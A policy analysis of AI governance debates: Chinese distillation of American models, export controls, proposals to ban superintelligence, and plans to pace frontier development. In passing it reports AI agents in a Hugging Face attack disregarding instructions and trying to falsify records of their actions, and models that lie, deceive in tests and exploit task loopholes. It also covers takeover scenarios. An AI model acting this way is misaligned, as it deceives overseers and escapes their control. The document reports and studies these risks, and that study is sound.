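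The third part of the China argument is that Chinese developers have taken abilities from American models through distillation. Some of this happens openly. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in a paper how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

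The American complaint about distillation concerns its scale and concealment. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, one of the three developers.

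| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

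Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025. They also say Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. Anthropic's own records still support the main accusation, but these errors are a reason for caution about the agencies' account of particular models.

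The three developers had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot responded in July, after people began to suspect that K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, denied this and credited the company's own architecture, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance, according to the same report.

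The next day, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who said that the accusation lacked evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

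Xian's reply is only partly convincing. The dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, but they don't rule out limited use of Fable 5 or heavier use of earlier Claude models. Anthropic's customers had already used Fable 5 briefly in June, before the government forced it off the market, and a developer can add distilled data late in training.

How much distillation contributes is therefore the harder question. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. A researcher at Zyphra, an American developer that also distils other models, supports the second view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). The researcher explains that distilled answers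 mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training rewards its successes. Amodei also claims less than the agencies do. He says distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but can't put it level or ahead.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. Anthropic and the security agencies agree that the technique itself is legitimate. They object to the false accounts, the evasion of regional limits and the use of a competitor's model against its terms. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest legal claim, although terms of service don't bind someone who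 never agreed to them. The firm also finds the complaint awkward coming from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

A crackdown on distilling closed models may become less effective as open models improve. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now use strong open-weight models as teachers, so they have less need for Claude or GPT.

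### What export controls can do

Export controls work when a government can monitor a point that goods must pass through, and published weights have no such point. A January 2025 American rule on exporting model weights left out open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce issues export controls on advanced computing chips*. Nobody can contain the distribution of these models after publication, which is the practical reason Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* gives for leaving them out.

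The government has more power over closed models than over open-weight ones. On June 12 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Officials were thus able to shut off two models whose use the developer could monitor, but they have no comparable power over GLM-5.3.

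Chips are easier to control because they are scarce and physically traceable. Restricting them can slow the training of the next Chinese model, and might make it safer for the United States to slow its own development. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). But chip controls do nothing about models that already exist, and export restrictions don't always prevent new ones. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 while on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company.

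The government could also forbid American cloud companies from hosting particular Chinese models. It used similar powers in 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Such a rule would significantly affect businesses, since few can run a model as large as K3 themselves, but attackers could rent computers in another country.

### Options between publishing and withholding

Some proposals would limit who gets a powerful model, or when, without keeping it closed for good. The oldest is staged release, which OpenAI used for its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse between releases. Staging gives a developer time to stop before publishing the strongest version, but the developer can't recall versions it has already published.

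Vetted access gives a model first to people with a good reason to use it. Anthropic did this in April with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. Commercial models often refuse to help security testers with authorised work, and Mishcon de Reya favours a version of vetted access for such professionals, provided they are accountable for what they do. In principle, a developer could also license the weights to a vetted hospital or security firm to run on its own computers. That would keep sensitive data in-house, but each extra copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

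Both approaches buy time, and the developer does not decide how much. GLM-5.3 gave the defenders in Project Glasswing about five months.

CFG proposes making release rules depend on a model's tested capabilities. Developers could publish weak models freely, but before releasing stronger ones they would have to give credible evidence that they had controlled the risks. One option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. CFG wants common standards because one company can currently withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar.

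Any rule limiting open-weight models needs a baseline. If regulators judge a model by its abilities alone, they might forbid an American company to publish one no more dangerous than GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download. If they judge it by marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond existing models and tools, they would have to allow the release. Each dangerous model published anywhere would then make the next one easier to approve.

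## The case for banning superintelligence or halting development

Limits on open-weight models affect who can get hold of a powerful system. People who want to ban superintelligence think nobody should build one yet, not even a careful company that keeps the weights locked away. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence may arrive soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make it reliably safe.
3. A failure could be irreversible.
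4. Competition stops any single developer from holding back.
5. So governments have to stop everyone.

One of the most detailed versions of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI staff including Scher and Abecassis, defends each step of the argument and includes a draft treaty.

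### How soon, and how safe

In about five years, AI systems went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. After that, they think, AI could become far more capable than people within months or a few years. Developments since then, such as Claude writing most of Anthropic's code, are consistent with the earlier dates, but they don't show that the remaining steps will go as quickly.

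Someone who distrusts such forecasts might prefer to stop later, when the danger is clearer. The MIRI researchers reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. During the wait, chips also spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres.

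This reply has some force even for people who expect superintelligence to take decades. But the same reasoning supported stopping at GPT-4, as the 2023 pause letter called for, and developers have since trained much stronger models without a catastrophe. Supporters of a halt can answer that this record is little evidence that systems that outperform their makers will be safe.

The second premise starts from the fact that training sets a model's weights automatically, and no engineer can write a goal into them or read one out. Despite developers' efforts, users still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues infer that if companies can't solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time.

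The most hopeful objection is that AI itself could do the safety research, so a short pause might be enough. Anthropic has a team working towards this. The MIRI researchers concede that it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now. But they worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that any system strong enough may already be dangerous. People would also have to trust the AI's results, or at least find a way to get honest work out of systems they don't trust.

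Expert opinion gives some support to the premise that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These are guesses, and most of the surveyed researchers put the chance below 10%. The failures of current models show that developers can't guarantee how a model will behave, but they don't show that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

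Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since nuclear power regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### Why failure might be permanent, and why companies don't stop

Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive most of the harms people fear from AI, including cyberattacks, mass unemployment and even wars. They treat a misaligned superintelligence differently because it could prevent anyone from correcting the mistake.

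People usually deal with dangerous technology by building defences and learning from accidents. The MIRI researchers doubt that this would work for AI. Some attacks may always take fewer resources than defending against them, and even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Scott Alexander would wait for a warning in the case of hacking, but he shares their doubt about AI takeover.

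The July attack on Hugging Face is mild evidence that weaker systems will give some warning before superintelligence is built, though a warning will help only if people act on it. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of what they had done, and investigators caught them, but those agents were not superintelligent.

Statements by the developers themselves support the premise about competition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes two from early 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

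Companies' earlier promises to stop on their own have not held any of them back for long. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists pledges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused its training after the July breach, though it still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

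If competition prevents one company from stopping, it would seem to prevent one country from stopping too. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and opponents of a halt usually add that China would continue development. Scher and colleagues accept this point. They estimate that an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore argue for a worldwide agreement.

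Sanders gives a political version of the same answer in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). He compares the task to nuclear arms control, which Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev despite loathing communism. Their talks show that rivals can make such deals, but training runs are harder to count than warheads and missile silos.

### Three designs for a prohibition

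Supporters of a halt agree on much of the argument but want different things from governments. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general models, while ControlAI lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. The table compares three written proposals, two of which set limits based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

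| | Superintelligence statement | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | September 2026 | November 2025 |
| What stops | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence, and for a time all work on models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Where | Not specified | United States | Worldwide |
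| When it ends | When scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Ban: never. Pause: when a new department is staffed and has made rules | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | Inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures |

A one-sentence statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). An unusually wide range of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national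 security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, says that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own leaders say its product might cause human extinction. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says in the same press release that experts "want to ban it". The two differ partly in emphasis. A company that could meet the conditions would face a safety rule, but no company can meet them now, so the immediate effect would be a ban.

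Russell's reading also fits the first condition better than the second. If the public opposed superintelligence for fear of losing jobs, the prohibition would remain even after every scientist agreed superintelligence was safe. Nobody can test a superintelligence before building one, so scientists would have to base their consensus on theory and experiments on weaker systems. The signatories don't say who would judge whether either condition had been met.

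### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed slightly between its first summary and its introduction. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Critics could have argued that some existing models already qualified. The bill as introduced covers a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence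 ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

The bill would pause work on advanced models immediately. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would then write safety rules. Once the rules were in place, any company that built or sold such models would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill includes prison terms, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, says means forced dissolution.

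The most far-reaching part of the bill may be its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar said the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Current models already deceive people in tests, so a strict regulator could use this clause against systems far short of superintelligence, though a lenient one might treat deception as a reason to look more closely.

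The pause has the opposite weakness, because it would end once the department had staff and rules, even if nobody had solved the safety problem. The permanent ban would still apply, but the department would have to recognise a superintelligence in advance, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably do.

Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". In September Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

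### The draft agreement

The MIRI proposal leaves a much larger safety margin. It would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the bill's limit and less than some models already in use required. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one above the limit. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

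The United States and China would lead the agreement and run its executive council. To enforce it, members would have to find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have physical access to large data centres to check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

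A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself. Better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate the researchers cite. At that rate, a system that once needed 10²⁴ operations to train would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

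That is why the agreement would also forbid some research, a step its designers call "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence gathering. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses of AI would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, the world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. They also say that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter parts later, as countries have often done with arms control.

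### What the public wants

Polls consistently find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of American adults said so, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported similar results from the AP-NORC Center, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The events of the summer seem to have changed few minds.

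Many people also say they would support a pause. In a survey of 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", 16% were against it and 17% were unsure, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The wording probably encouraged people to agree, because the question began with the statement that some experts had proposed the idea, and it included no drawbacks.

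In an October poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both policies. Many respondents were probably expressing general unease rather than choosing between the two.

Tegmark overstates the poll's findings further when he says 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He gets that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported current unregulated development. The remaining 95% include people who want ordinary safety rules, and presumably people with no opinion.

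CBS News' September 2026 poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The difference from the earlier polls suggests that "pause" is popular partly because it sounds temporary.

Many people worry about the worst outcomes, but that doesn't translate directly into support for a ban either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The public seems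 ready to accept strict rules and a slower pace, but none of these polls included a question about a permanent ban enforced with prison sentences.

### The case against a halt

Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple enough that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would keep going. He also expects AI to bring decades of medical progress within a few years. On that view, a long halt would lead to many preventable deaths and might leave the technology to authoritarian governments. His later support for coordinated slowing is consistent with this position, because he still wants development to continue.

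Supporters of a halt reply that even a simple recipe needs thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could control the supply, at least for now. Supporters would also keep today's models and allow new specialised ones, so medicine could still advance. This only partly answers the objection, because much of what Amodei hopes for would come from general systems that can do their own research, which the MIRI agreement would forbid.

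The weight that the lost benefits deserve depends largely on the size of the risk. If superintelligence has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, it is hard to think of a medical advance that would justify building it before that risk falls. If the chance is one in ten thousand, a delay of several decades looks much harder to defend. Experts' estimates of the risk vary too widely to settle the question.

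Opponents also fear the powers governments would need to enforce a halt, including tracking chips, watching training runs and questioning researchers about their work. An authoritarian government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider the alternative worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison depends on superintelligence being close and its owners being able to keep control of it, so people who doubt either will be more concerned about the surveillance.

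An agreement could also break down if one member suspected another of secretly building a superintelligence and decided that the safest course was to build its own first. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that world leaders could face this choice, and they don't claim to know how well inspections would prevent it.

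## The case for slowing development without stopping it

People who want to slow AI development share much of the alarm of those who want to halt it, but they want companies to keep building stronger models. A pause stops training above some level until a set date or until a condition is met, while pacing puts more time between levels. Under pacing, a company could still train a new model but might have to test it for two months before using it to help build a successor.

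Slowing development differs from stopping it partly in degree. In November 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks, in effect pausing part of one company's work.

### What the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want

Signatories to the July 28 petition asked the American government to prepare by backing international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the companies want neutral, government-backed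 rules that bind all of them at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies. On the day Zhao signed, his employer, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

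Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (about 2%). The petition is therefore better evidence of what many senior researchers think than of opinion across the companies.

The modest request attracted people who disagree about what should come next. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the world to be able to impose an indefinite ban at short notice. Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants a halt, complained that the wording was too soft because readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares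 Soares's fear of extinction, agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Six weeks after the petition, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for the industry to start slowing down. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them could reveal little about dangerous behaviour. He considers current models a "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. He argues that with even an extra year or two, researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

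Two developments persuaded him that the time was needed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepts that it did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and it goes far beyond anything the agents did in July.

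### Is progress speeding up?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

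The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's score on the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

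METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits Amodei's account fairly well. People still do the most important work, because AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of training by itself. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

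Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. It took no payment and disclosed that one of its researchers had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down.

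Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a large speed-up. They are therefore unlikely to have simply found what they were looking for. He supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. If lawmakers kept the missing evidence confidential, a subpoena would let them see it without giving it to competitors.

Anthropic was more guarded in public than in private. In its August risk report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an unpublished version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk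 of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR also measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

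These tasks have answers that a computer can check, which suits reinforcement learning. The method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If good judgement remains scarce in models, people will continue to limit the pace of AI research, and full automation may take longer than the time horizons suggest.

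The evidence for acceleration is good, though the size of the acceleration is uncertain. It is less clear whether safety work is falling behind. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

### Amodei's plan

The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that outsiders could verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

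In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, and would work as follows:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
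2. The government or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company's precautions were adequate.
4. A "speed limit" would delay the use of a new model to build better ones.
5. Models above certain levels of capability could not go ahead unless safety and security had improved to match.

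Anthropic also took several steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

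The six-week delay gives Anthropic time to better protect its model weights and work on alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### What a speed limit would restrict

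Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of work. At one end, companies have used AI for years on small jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. His speed limit is meant to set a boundary somewhere between these two cases.

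The limit would be a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, though its researchers could keep using older models. Regulators would need a way to tell when a model was "significantly" more capable, which uses counted as improving future models, and when the waiting period began, but they would not have to measure the speed of progress.

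*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), written before Amodei's second essay, describes in detail how a developer could be made to wait before using a new model internally. The waiting period would start when the developer sent an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the model's exact weights. Until the period ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one version to deal with a specific incident.

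Under this design, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang worries that banning further training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

Defining which uses count is harder. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security research, but the same experiment can serve both exempt and non-exempt purposes. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. A company could label much of its ordinary development as safety work unless someone inside the company was checking.

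The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would start it only when the company releases the model to the public. He thinks a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less with building its successor (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Under his rule, Anthropic's pause on releases would also stop it from using its new models for research. But the rule would give every company a reason to release models sooner.

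### How much time would it buy?

A 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each model. It is still fairly short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

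*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He found that Anthropic's six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. In his model, research matters more than any single training run, and Anthropic's research did not stop.

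Both studies use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Lifland works, so they do not confirm each other. The project expects AI research to speed up sharply once AI automates it, and someone who expects a slower change would get different numbers. But even if the estimates are too low by half, a 60-day wait would not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would take a wait of almost six months. Amodei's proposal would let the agency extend the wait that long, but his opening figure is much shorter.

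Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. Regulators could enforce such a cap without deciding which models were significantly more capable. The AI Futures Project has also suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research. Lifland still welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise the technique before a longer wait becomes necessary.

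### Other plans for a slowdown

Other supporters of pacing disagree with Amodei about who should slow development, and how soon.

| Proposal | Who would act | When | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | An international organisation | When needed | Safety and society can keep up |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The United States, China and other major powers | As soon as they can agree | Superintelligence arrives around 2040 |
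| State lawmakers, September 2026 | Frontier companies, with outside verification | Immediately | Safety is clearly ahead of capabilities |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Companies first, then governments | Immediately | Not specified; he hopes for an extra year or two |

OpenAI's position has become more urgent. In June Pachocki and Sam Altman proposed an international body that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. When OpenAI endorsed the petition in July, it still placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future". By September, after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's partial pause, Pachocki was warning against continuing at full speed.

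The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In July it proposed a verified slowdown that would postpone superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and publish almost everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's researchers, said the extra time would help society prepare and solve technical problems.

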